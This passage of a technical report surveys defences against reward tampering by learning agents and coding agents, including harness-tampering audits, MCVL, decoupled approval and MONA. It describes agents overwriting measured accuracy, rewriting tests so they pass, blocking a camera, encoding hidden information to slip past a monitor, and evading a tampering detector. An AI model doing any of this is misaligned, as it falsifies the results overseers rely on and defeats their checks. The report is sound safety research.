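Direct learning is the most demanding approach. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that nobody observes Θ∗, so the agent cannot learn from its data how the user's corrections relate to it, and the designers have to specify that relationship. One proposal assumes that users act roughly rationally towards their goals, but this doesn't describe corrections that the agent has falsified. Direct learning is also easy to implement incorrectly. A program that infers its best guess of Θ∗ from the data so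 far, then scores every imagined future with that guess, is a TI-ignoring agent. A direct learning agent has to account for what it would learn during each future.

The team needs to know much less to use the untouched copy, only who made each change. But they may not be able to tell if the agent has the user's credentials and can submit changes under the user's name.

### When changes carry over between rounds

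Some agents are designed to improve themselves by repeatedly editing their harness, the software that runs the model, gives it tools and manages its memory. The system tries each new version on a set of tasks and keeps some of them, so an edit in one round can affect the score in every later round.

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for edits of this kind that break an integrity requirement. In their opening example, most of the edit is harmless, but two lines replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it.

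They classify each case by what the affected code does and which obligation the edit breaks. The code may execute a version, evaluate it, select versions to keep, record results or pass material on to later rounds. The seven obligations are valid measurement, faithful records, correct procedure, authorised access, intact protected files, accurate attribution of results and completeness. The overwritten accuracy breaks the obligation to keep faithful records. The labels don't depend on the model's intent or on whether the edit raised the score, so the category is much wider than reward tampering.

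No verified labels exist for real harness changes, so the researchers made their own test set. They had GPT-5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits into recorded changes from three systems. Each pair had a tampering edit and a harmless one, written for the same place in the code and with the same apparent purpose. When models were told which edit to judge, Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate, at 90.4%. Finding the edits unaided was harder. GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones, for $7.90. GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% and wrongly flagged 9.3%, for $244.

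Wang, Zhang and Shao chose Luna to audit the published runs of five systems. ScientistOne is a borderline case because it modifies its task workspace rather than its own harness.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

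The table shows how often one model, Luna, suspected tampering in a whole iteration, but Luna's 6.3% false-positive rate applies to single edits. If Luna had an independent 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each edit, it would flag an iteration of ten harmless edits 48% of the time. Luna may wrongly flag ordinary edits less often than ones written to resemble tampering, and it misses about a quarter of the real cases, so the true rates could be lower or higher than the table's. The researchers checked a sample of the real findings by hand.

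In HyperAgents, 59% of findings concerned code that evaluates results, which is close to reward tampering. But in AFlow, 48% concerned attribution, such as crediting a result to the wrong version, which doesn't necessarily raise a score.

Many findings persisted into the final best agents, which carried an average of 5.2 in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM. Some of these dated from the first ten iterations of runs that lasted 80 to 100. AFlow's final agents carried 0.3 on average. Persistence alone doesn't show that tampering helped a version get selected, since false positives also have more time to accumulate in longer runs, and an edit can survive because it came with a real improvement.

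Persistent changes create a problem for any design that saves the grader at the start of each round. If the agent changes the evaluation code in round 3 to report 1.0, the copy saved for round 4 already contains the change. Under a current-reward-function objective, the agent then evaluates future outcomes with the altered code, and a TI-considering agent has a reason to protect that code. A team can avoid this by keeping the evaluation, selection and recording code from before the first round and applying only changes that people have made or approved. The agent can still improve its other tools without approval.

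## Rejecting training updates that the agent's current values score lower

A team that scores with a saved grader has to identify the grader's files and keep the agent away from them. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) propose MCVL, a method that leaves the grader exposed. The agent may still receive a false reward, but it discards the experience if learning from it would make the agent worse by its current values. They describe MCVL as a practical version of current utility optimisation, the idea behind the current-reward-function objective, for algorithms that estimate the value of each action, such as Q-learning. They say an update induces reward hacking if it raises the observed return and lowers the intended one, which covers both tampering and gaming.

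### How the check works

MCVL works with a learner that stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Each piece of experience is a transition, which consists of a state s, an action a, the observed reward r and the next state. The agent also learns two functions. The reward model R̂(s, a) predicts the observed reward, and the value function Q(s, a) estimates the total reward from that point on. Both start from a seed dataset that contains no hacking. After that, the algorithm handles each new transition as follows:

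1. If the observed reward is close to the reward model's prediction, add the transition to the buffer without a check.
2. Otherwise, copy the agent's networks twice and train both copies for the same number of updates, one on the buffer alone and the other on the buffer plus the new transition.
3. Run the two resulting policies from the same starting states for n steps, and score them with R̂ and Q as they stand now.
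4. Keep the transition if the copy trained on it scores at least as high as the other. If not, discard it and restart the episode.

The score of one run is its estimated return:

Ĝ = R̂(s₀, a₀) + γR̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

As before, γ discounts later rewards, and the last term estimates the rewards after step n. Both functions stay fixed during scoring, so a false reward can't raise its own score.

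In this paper's version of the rocks-and-diamonds game, a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. When the agent first uses the switch and pushes in a rock, it receives far more reward than the reward model predicts, which triggers the check. The copy trained on this transition learns to collect rocks. The frozen reward model still scores rocks at about −1, so the copy that collects diamonds scores higher and the agent discards the transition.

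A planner with a current-reward-function objective would have no reason to press the switch. An MCVL agent may press it while exploring, but doesn't learn to press it again. Like the realistic agent of the 2016 theory, an MCVL agent may reject legitimate corrections. If its seed data had taught it to prefer rocks and a user then corrected the reward to favor diamonds, its current values would give collecting diamonds a lower score, so it might reject the update. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial estimator can entrench bad preferences.

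### The 2ε guarantees

The guarantees assume that the estimated return of each forecast policy is within ε of its true return, measured by the intended reward. Each estimate can be wrong by at most ε, so the difference between them can be wrong by at most 2ε. It follows that:

- MCVL rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, compared with leaving it out.
- MCVL never rejects a transition that would raise the true return by 2ε or more.

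Suppose that ε is 0.5 and that the policy trained without the new transition has a true return of 10.

| True return with the transition | Possible estimates | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | Without: at least 9.5. With: at most 9.0 | Always rejects |
| 9.2 | Without: 9.5. With: 9.7 | May accept a harmful transition |
| 10.8 | Without: 10.5. With: 10.3 | May reject a useful transition |
| 11.5 | Without: at most 10.5. With: at least 11.0 | Always accepts |

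If the rollouts use the environment's true dynamics, and there are enough of them to average out chance, ε is at most

ε_R(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿε_Q

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function. With the default settings for the gridworlds, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, this is about 15.7ε_R + 0.21ε_Q. A reward error of 0.01 and a value error of 1 then give an ε of about 0.37, so a transition that lowers the true return by up to 0.74 could get through.

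These are the largest errors over all states and actions, including tampered states that the seed data never covered. The guarantee assumes that the estimator is accurate in the states where the observed reward is wrong, and Opryshko and colleagues say nothing ensures this in general. They expect the real margin to be smaller than 2ε, because one estimator scores both policies and many of its errors cancel. But the guarantee covers only one transition at a time, and the agent keeps retraining the estimator on what it accepts, so small losses could add up over many transitions.

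### Seven tasks

The experiments cover four gridworlds and three simulated robots. The last column shows how the formal definitions apply to each task. In the robot tasks, the simulator adds a bonus to represent the tampering or sensor fault.

| Task | Source of unintended reward | Formal category |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A tile that pays +5 but leads the agent to move the box the wrong way | Gaming |
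| Absent Supervisor | A shortcut that costs reward only when a supervisor is present | Gaming |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket that makes every tile look like a watered tomato | Input tampering |
| Rocks and Diamonds | The switch | Reward function tampering |
| Reacher, a robot arm | A hidden button that pays +50 | Reward function tampering |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | A sensor that fails under hard impacts at speed | Input tampering |
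| HalfCheetah, a running robot | A sensor that fails when the robot runs fast and low | Input tampering |

The seed data for the gridworlds came from safe versions without the hack. Random movements provided enough seed data for the robots because such movements rarely trigger the bonus. Opryshko and colleagues compared MCVL with the same learner without the check, an oracle trained on the intended reward, and a policy that stopped learning after the seed phase. They ran each method with ten random seeds.

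The unprotected learners hacked, while MCVL ended up performing comparably to the oracle on all seven tasks. The policy that stopped learning did much worse on the robot tasks, so MCVL was not avoiding hacks simply by refusing to learn. In a version of Box Moving where the +5 tile didn't interfere, MCVL rejected no updates and learned the best policy.

In Tomato Watering, MCVL avoided the bucket only because the researchers scored its forecasts with a model that tracked the real tomatoes. This greatly limits the result, because a designer with such a model already has inputs that the agent can't falsify. The other main experiments also used the true dynamics for scoring, although a learned model worked just as well in Box Moving.

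### Which parts of the method matter

Opryshko and colleagues tested how much the check contributed by removing it. They froze the reward model after the seed phase and had the agent keep learning from the model's predictions instead of the observed rewards. This simpler agent, which is close to one trained with a saved grader, matched the oracle on five of the seven tasks. In Absent Supervisor, where the frozen model was inaccurate, nine of the simpler agent's ten runs did worse than the worst oracle run. The agent with the check also did better in Tomato Watering, but it used the accurate model there, so the comparison isn't fair.

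Most of the protection in these tasks therefore seems to come from keeping the earlier reward function. A coding team can save an exact copy of its grader instead of learning an approximation. But a saved grader keeps its mistakes, and MCVL's estimator likewise learns to value the wrong thing if the seed data rewards it. The paper's example is a boat-racing game that rewards collecting boosts, where an agent can collect them repeatedly instead of following the track.

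The length of the forecasts also matters, because comparing the policy before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking. By the time the policy visibly changed, the reward model and the value function had already come to favour the hack. Both forecasts are necessary because, when the researchers compared one forecast with the current policy in early trials, a copy trained on a hack could win simply by having trained for longer and improved in other ways. Discarding rejected transitions worked better than replacing their rewards with large penalties, which stopped later forecasts from learning the hack and so made it harder to detect.

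Some failures came from fairly small changes to the environment. Increasing the number of supervisors from one to ten, which changed only what the agent saw, made detection less consistent, as did removing two walls. In Box Moving, MCVL without any pretraining did no better than the unprotected learner, but 300 steps of pretraining were enough for all ten seeds.

The usual defence against reward hacking in language models is to penalise moving away from the initial model, though *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects omit this penalty. Opryshko and colleagues tested whether a similar penalty could work in their gridworlds. In Rocks and Diamonds, no penalty weight ranked the oracle above both the initial policy and the hacking policy in any of the ten seeds, because a penalty strong enough to rule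 out the hack also ruled out the improvement to the oracle.

### What a coding version would need

A team would first need seed rollouts without tampering. It could collect them in a few carefully isolated environments, but even a few take work to isolate. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that its coding agent obtained reference solutions through the repository's history, download tools, the Python package installer and Python's networking libraries. The developers blocked all network access except to approved services. A reward model trained on rollouts that include such copying could learn that copied fixes are normal.

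If a team could isolate every environment this well, it could train in them directly and wouldn't need the check. MCVL would be useful if a small, clean set of tasks could protect training on a much larger set that nobody has cleaned. This requires an estimator that works on unfamiliar projects, which the experiment with ten supervisors suggests could be difficult.

The estimator would also have to score rollouts by whether the code is correct, not whether the tests pass. In clean rollouts of the date-parsing task, every score of 1 comes with both a working function and a report that all ten tests passed, so a reward model could learn to predict the score from either. If it uses the report, it will predict a reward of 1 for a rollout that rewrites the tests. The observed reward is also 1, so the rollout enters training without a check. If it uses the code, it will predict 0, and the mismatch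 will trigger the check. An honest repair of a task that the model usually fails would also be unexpected, so some of the most useful rollouts would trigger the check too.

Even an estimator that judges code perfectly could accept a test edit. In the earlier group of seven honest failures and one test edit, the toy policy doesn't change if the edit is left out. The table shows what happens if a forecast repeats the update with the edit included.

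| Updates with the edit | Fails honestly | Edits the tests | Repairs the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0% | 5.0% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 89.5% | 9.2% | 1.32% |
| 4 | 55.9% | 41.9% | 2.23% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 94.4% | 0.96% |

The estimator scores each policy by its share of repairs, which rises at first and then falls. The edit would therefore be accepted under a forecast of one or four updates, because the policy trained on it scores lower only at nine. The designer could make the estimator penalise edits, but an estimator that recognises edits could reject them without a forecast.

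Long forecasts would take a lot of compute. On the robot tasks, MCVL took between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long as ordinary training, even with small networks and a replay buffer. GRPO normally generates new rollouts for every update. If each forecast took nine ordinary training steps, one check, which needs two forecasts, would take 18. Nine checks would take 162 steps, more than the entire 160-step run by Lu and colleagues, not counting scoring. Checking several suspicious rollouts together would take less compute, but it could reject legitimate repairs along with test edits.

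Reusing old rollouts would avoid generating new ones, but *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that stale or filtered rollouts can change which objective the updates optimise. MCVL changes the objective by design, but a forecast built from stale rollouts may not predict what real training would do.

### Filters for language-model training

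Researchers have built filters for language models that need less compute, mostly to make training more efficient. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) call it "computationally prohibitive" to update the model on each candidate problem and measure the result, so *GradAlign* compares gradients instead. If the gradient from a training problem points in a similar direction to the gradient from a small trusted set, the update should improve performance on that set.

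*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) introduces I-PPO, the closest match to MCVL, which filters individual rollouts. Before each round of updates, I-PPO takes the dot product of each rollout's gradient and the gradient that would make human-preferred solutions more likely. It discards rollouts with a negative dot product and weights each of the others by the size of its dot product. The calculation takes about 0.12 seconds per rollout. I-PPO significantly outperformed the standard methods in 36 of 45 comparisons on mathematics, physics and social reasoning, with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Rollouts that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning were more common among those it discarded.

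The trusted set would be easy to build for many coding tasks, because those taken from a project's history come with the original fix. But I-PPO accounts only for the effect of one small step. In the toy policy, the gradients for a test edit and a repair have a dot product of about 0.83, because both make honest failure less likely. I-PPO would therefore keep the edit, and would start discarding edits only when they made up nearly half of all rollouts. A real model's gradients could behave differently, and Shu and colleagues did not test the method on tampering.

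GradAlign also uses a trusted set, but it selects whole problems, so it can't keep an honest repair and discard a test edit on the same task. When Yang and colleagues replaced the rewards on half the training problems with coin flips, only 17.8% of the problems GradAlign first selected were corrupted, but this rose to 29.9% after 100 steps. Random rewards are easier to deal with than tampering because they don't consistently reinforce any behaviour. The method increased compute by about 65%.

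Some filters have no trusted standard. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) judge each piece of experience by whether it helps the model repeat actions that scored well in the same batch. If those scores come from a grader the agent has altered, the filter can favour the tampering. *RL-IF* (2026) is closer to MCVL's pair of forecasts because it estimates how training would have gone without a given record, but this is a first-order approximation, and its language-model test concerned toxic text.

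Two other methods have been more useful against reward hacking itself, although neither was designed for edited graders. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict every update to directions learned from a few clean supervised steps. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose prompts leaked the answers. The true reward fell to 0 by the second pass through the data with ordinary training, but stayed between 0.51 and 0.53 with the restriction. The study is preliminary, and its method changes every update instead of accepting or rejecting particular rollouts. An update in a clean direction could still make test edits more likely if edits and repairs rely on the same skills.

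In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) sort rollouts into two clusters by their gradients, then inspect 16 examples from each to decide which cluster contains the hacks. On programming problems with leaked hints, their detector had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed hacks and false alarms, of about 80%, compared with about 10% for a monitor that read the model's reasoning. Further training on rollouts chosen with the detector reduced hacking. The method identifies hacks by their similarity to one another and does not predict what the model would learn from them.

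An earlier copy of the model can also help filter rollouts. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a small classifier attached to a frozen base model to find rollouts whose written reasoning is only for show, then sets their reward to 0 and excludes them from the update. If such a classifier could detect test edits, then in a group with one edit, one repair and six honest failures, the repair would get an advantage of 2.65, the same as with a saved grader. The edit would get 0 instead of −0.38, so the update would not directly discourage it.

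Teams can also check larger changes than single updates. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems that evaluate whole checkpoints, or revisions to an agent's harness, and keep only those that perform well. This takes far less compute than making a pair of forecasts for each suspicious rollout, but comparing a new checkpoint with an old one has the flaw that Opryshko and colleagues found in their early trials. The new checkpoint may score higher because of everything else it learned, even if it also learned to edit tests.

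None of these methods trains the model once with a suspicious rollout and once without it, then compares the two results using the values the model had before either run. MCVL itself has no published test on a language model.

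## Feedback on proposed actions and short planning horizons

MCVL must detect a suspicious reward before the model learns from it. Two other methods do not block false rewards but change which behaviour gets credit for them. In decoupled approval, the agent takes one action and learns from feedback on another, so tampering does not reinforce itself. In MONA, the training program evaluates each step separately, so an early step gets no credit for later tampering that it makes possible.

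### One action to take, another to judge

Uesato and colleagues begin with a procedure that would work but is too slow to use. The agent describes an action to a supervisor, the supervisor scores it, and only then does the agent carry it out. The action can't corrupt its own score, because the score already exists when the action happens. Decoupled approval aims for the same effect without making the agent wait. Each step goes as follows:

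1. The agent samples two actions independently from its policy π: an action a to take, and a query k to ask about.
2. It takes action a, which moves the environment from state s to state s′.
3. The supervisor gives k an approval score δ(s, k), which accounts for the long-term consequences of k.
4. The agent receives a score d, which is the approval of k plus any corruption that a has caused.
5. The training program updates the policy's parameters: θ ← θ + α d ∇ log π(k | s), where α is the step size.

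If k were always the same action as a, this would be an ordinary policy gradient on approval.

The proof assumes that the corruption adds an offset c(s′), which depends on the state the agent has reached but not on the query. A button that adds 10 to every score would be an example. The expected update is then

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

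The last term factors into a product because s′ depends on a, and the agent chose k independently of a. In the second factor, weighting each ∇ log π(k | s) by its probability π(k | s) gives ∇π(k | s), and these add up to the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. This leaves the update the agent would have received from uncorrupted approval.

In ordinary training, the term can't be split because the action that causes the offset also gets the score. Decoupling removes the resulting push towards tampering, even if the supervisor can't recognise the tampering.

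The action the agent takes and the action it asks about are independent only for a given policy. This caused a problem when Uesato and colleagues adapted the method to Q-learning, where estimates build up while the policy changes. Whenever the policy favours tampering, the agent is more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering, so queries about tampering tend to coincide with inflated scores. They corrected for this by making larger updates for queries that were unlikely under the policy. In a game with two actions, one of which added 10 to the next score, the corrected version favoured the right action on more than 80% of steps in 98 of 100 runs. Without the correction, this happened in 15 runs, and without decoupling it never happened.

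A coding team could recreate the problem by pooling scores from several checkpoints to estimate the value of a test edit. Suppose one checkpoint edits the tests in 5% of rollouts and another in 50%, and each edit adds 1 to the score of the accompanying query. If the team collects equally many queries from each checkpoint, proposed edits receive an average bonus of 0.46 and all other proposals 0.21, because most of the proposed edits come from the checkpoint that also makes the most edits.

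### Blocks that store the reward

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a set of simulated 3D environments in which feedback reaches the agent through physical objects. The distance between two blocks stores each score, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a door is worth 10. The agent opens the door by standing on a sensor, and the episode ends when it takes the large apple.

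The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. They trained a network on the true rewards to produce the approval scores, and did not try to make it penalise tampering.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
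| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had no reason to touch the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidental collisions. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate. Decoupling cut tampering by more than half for both algorithms, but most of the improvement over the standard agent came from the switch to approval, before decoupling. The approval agents optimised only the next score, and that score came from a network that could already do the task. The table doesn't show how much each of these two changes contributed. The policy-gradient agents' returns differ by only 0.3, which is within the variation between the two seeds.

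The detector's failure is also relevant to coding. It had caught every episode in which a separate standard agent tampered. The agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

In a second task, all the approval agents tampered in 3% of episodes or fewer, with or without decoupling, compared with 68% for the standard agent. The approval network for that task had been trained to avoid tampering, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of decoupling. A test on 1,000 small, randomly generated environments isolated that effect better. The decoupled policy gradient reached 80% of the approving agent's return in all of them, while the version without decoupling did so in only 35%.

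### A test edit that passes everything

To apply decoupled approval to the date-parsing task, we can treat a whole rollout as one action. The model samples two rollouts, carries out the first in the project, and submits the source code from the second for scoring. The grader runs this code against the test file that the first rollout left behind. We assume for now that the model can write the second rollout without running anything.

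If the first rollout replaces the tests with ones that pass any code, every query scores 1. This raises a broken function's score by 1 but leaves a repair's score unchanged, so it isn't an additive offset and the proof doesn't cover it. Uesato and colleagues note only that an agent can't learn anything if a constant always replaces its feedback.

An intermediate case is more realistic, and the following calculation is this report's own. Let p be the probability that the rollout the agent carries out overwrites every score with a constant b. With probability 1 − p the query gets its true approval. Because the agent chooses the query independently, the expected update is

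(1 − p) E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + p b E[∇ log π(k)] = (1 − p) E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)]

The constant disappears for the same reason the offset did. The update points in the right direction, but its size is multiplied by 1 − p. At p = 0.05 the update keeps 95% of its size, and at p = 1 it is zero, so a model that always makes this edit would never unlearn it.

The result also holds for GRPO if one executed rollout determines the test file for a whole group of queries. With probability p, all the queries get the same score, so every advantage is 0. Otherwise, the group produces its normal update.

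### Edits that favour particular answers

The edit in the original example is worse, because it rewrites three tests to expect the wrong dates. An unrepaired function then scores 1 and a repaired one scores 0. If the model makes this edit with probability p, a query with true approval δ has an average score of (1 − p)δ + p(1 − δ), or p + (1 − 2p)δ. The constant term p cancels, leaving the correct update multiplied by 1 − 2p. Once the model makes this edit in more than half of its rollouts, the update reverses and trains the model not to repair the function.

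A third kind of edit raises the scores of proposals that resemble it. Suppose the agent adds a rule that passes any source file containing a certain comment, and always puts that comment in its own code when it edits the tests. A proposed edit then gets a score of 1 whenever the executed rollout also made the edit. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing because they raise the observed feedback for queries about the same action.

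The table compares these cases for the toy policy, which fails honestly in 94% of rollouts, edits the tests in 5% and repairs the function in 1%. Each entry is the expected push, in thousandths, that a plain policy gradient gives to a behaviour's number.

| Feedback | Fails honestly | Edits the tests | Repairs the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| True approval | −9.40 | −0.50 | +9.90 |
| Ordinary training | −56.40 | +47.00 | +9.40 |
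| Decoupled, edit passes everything | −8.93 | −0.48 | +9.41 |
| Decoupled, edit rewards the broken function | −8.46 | −0.45 | +8.91 |
| Decoupled, edit rewards its own comment | −11.75 | +1.88 | +9.88 |

In the last case, decoupling still reinforces the edit, but about 25 times less than ordinary training does. The reinforcement grows as edits become more common, because the executed rollout and the query are then more likely to contain the same edit. Uesato and colleagues suspect that some guarantee still holds if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to later work. They also consider their assumption about additive corruption too strong for many real settings.

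### Edits that last

These calculations assume that the edit affects only one round of scoring. In REALab, moving one of the two blocks corrupts only the next score, but moving the other corrupts every score from then on.

Suppose a team reuses the same test file across rollouts, and each executed rollout has a 5% chance of permanently altering it. The chance that the file is still intact after n rollouts is 0.95ⁿ, which is 49% after 14 rollouts and 0.6% after 100. If the edit makes every solution pass, the expected update shrinks by the same factor, so learning almost stops. If the edit rewards the broken function, the expected update points the wrong way from the fourteenth rollout onwards, even though the model still edits the tests in only 5% of rollouts.

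The team can prevent this by restoring the grader from a saved copy before each round. But if the restoration is complete, the saved copy already stops the edit from earning reward, and decoupling adds nothing. Decoupling is useful only against tampering that gets past the restoration and doesn't outlast the round.

### Judging work that nobody has run

The second rollout is harder to produce than these examples suggest. If nobody runs the first command the model proposes, the model has no output to read before writing the next, so the rollout can't continue past its first step.

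One option is to run the proposed rollout in a separate container. But the grader then has to run the resulting code, which can corrupt its own score, for example by exiting early. This makes the query an executed action, which decoupling was meant to avoid. Decoupled approval therefore works much better with a judge that reads the proposal than with a grader that runs it.

The other option is to treat each command as a separate action. The supervisor would then judge a proposal such as "add a branch for day-first dates to the parser" without seeing what happens next. Uesato and colleagues expect approval to be harder to give here, because the supervisor has to imagine how the environment would respond. Their proof assumes accurate approval, and in the REALab experiments that approval came from a network trained on the true rewards. A judge of coding commands would have to predict whether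 a search or a small edit will help fix a bug that nobody has found yet.

They suggest that supervisors could approve higher-level actions, such as instructions to another controller. For a coding agent, this might be a short plan for the next stage of the repair. A plan is easier to judge than a command, but it can lead to a long series of commands that the supervisor hasn't individually approved, any of which might tamper with the grader.

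### Rewarding each step separately

The approval agents in REALab tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples, but they didn't go out of their way to find the blocks. They had no reason to, since each action earned only its own score. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, applies this idea to language models.

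Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step i to increase the sum of its own reward and all later rewards:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval:

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

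Suppose the agent in the date-parsing task first rewrites the three tests and then declares the task finished, which runs the tests. In the group with one test edit and seven honest failures, GRPO gives both steps an advantage of 2.65. With MONA, the passing score counts only towards the second step, and the first is rewarded according to the overseer's approval of the edit. Even if the overseer doesn't recognise the edit as tampering and approves of it as much as any other step, training doesn't favour the edit over other steps.

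Farquhar and colleagues prove this with the path rule for single decisions. In the MONA diagram, the only utility nodes for the action at step i are that step's reward and approval. No later state or reward leads to either of them, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on anything later. It does have one on the present state and on the approval itself, so it could still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad step is good.

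The theorem is about incentives, and MONA doesn't guarantee that a model will never tamper over several steps. The first step of a hack might happen to look useful, or the model might have learned the hack elsewhere.

### When the model writes its own tests

The experiment closest to a coding agent's work used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. The model first wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward was another Gemini copy's score for the tests' validity and correctness, which ignored how much of the problem they covered. The second reward was the share of the model's own tests that its code passed, minus a small penalty for each character of code. The researchers trained on 649 problems, evaluated on another 500, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

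Both methods used the same two rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted towards the tests. It did under ordinary training, so the model could gain by writing tests that made the next step easier.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both models were writing better code, but the ordinary model's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalising words in a string, it tested only single words, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary model was typically writing one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, its tests repeated a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged, while the MONA model's code sorted the list. Later, the ordinary model switched to returning a constant that matched its repeated test.

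The MONA model earned less observed reward than the ordinary model but did better on held-out tests. Both models had tried hacks during training, so MONA did not succeed simply because its model never came across one.

An agent that is asked to write tests and writes easy ones is gaming its reward rather than tampering with it, but the causal path is the same. The first step changes the tests, and the tests determine the later reward. In both cases, MONA prevents the later reward from reinforcing the first step.

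Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers artificially created room for improvement by telling it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions. They think this instruction affected what the model explored and learned. The task also has only two steps, while a real repair may take dozens.

### Blocking a camera

A gridworld called Camera Dropbox allowed longer sequences of actions. The agent pushes boxes into a hole on a four-by-four grid, earning 1 for each box and losing 0.01 for each step. The designers want only one box in the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other in, and then push in the first. Blocking the camera is closest to input tampering.

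The second box is worth as much as 100 steps, and an episode lasts at most 50. An agent that can plan far enough ahead therefore always gains by blocking the camera if it has time to finish.

Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in a single box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but a range of horizons still gave good performance without hacking. If blocking the camera required more boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead. A designer who doesn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes can't use this result to choose a horizon.

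They also trained neural networks on the same game with PPO, a common policy-gradient method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data they released:

| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with accurate approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In another experiment, the network started out blocking the camera in every episode, and training with MONA stopped this. The result is encouraging for efforts to correct coding agents that have already learned to edit tests, although the approval in this experiment came from a perfect solution to the game.

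### Approval that depends on the outcome

An overseer could make better predictions by watching what happens after each step, but this can reintroduce reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues show this with simulated loan applications. The model first summarises an application without stating the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. In their data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

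MONA reached roughly this limit. With ordinary training, the model exceeded it by hiding the nationality in the tone of the summary, which a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not catch. In another version of MONA, a frozen model made the decision from each summary, and the result served as approval for the summary. The trained model learned to influence the frozen model through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again.

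A coding team could easily make the same mistake. To judge a command, the team might let a frozen copy of the agent finish the task from that point and then run the project's tests. A command that rewrites a failing test would then earn high approval, because the frozen copy would be more likely to pass. Approval has to come from a prediction about whether the command helps, made without looking at the later test score.

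A prediction can have the same flaw if the predictor is good enough. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer that relies on a prediction market. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly expect a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why. Farquhar and colleagues think the best choice will often be an overseer that predicts how useful an action is without observing what the agent does next.

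### Tampering in one step

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the Python experiment, the model could have written good tests and then hard-coded the ten expected answers, and its second reward would have been just as high.

The designer of a coding agent chooses how large a step is. If a step is a whole rollout, the final test score is the reward for that step, and MONA without a separate overseer is the same as ordinary training. If a step is one command, the agent can still write a script that edits the tests and ends the task. If the tests run after every command and their score is the reward, a test edit can also raise the agent's reward immediately. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, and argue that hacks within one step are usually easier to detect and prevent.

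Under the assumptions above, decoupling can prevent a step from increasing its reward by corrupting its own feedback. MONA prevents a step from increasing its reward through later feedback, but still rewards the step based on its own feedback. Decoupled approval also ignores later scores, so it provides both protections, but it requires feedback on an action that the agent may not have taken.

Giving feedback on small steps requires many judgments. If each of the 40,960 rollouts in the small training run by Lu and colleagues had 50 commands, an overseer would have to judge about two million commands. A team would almost certainly have to use a language model as the overseer, and the agent could then learn to write commands that this model overrates.

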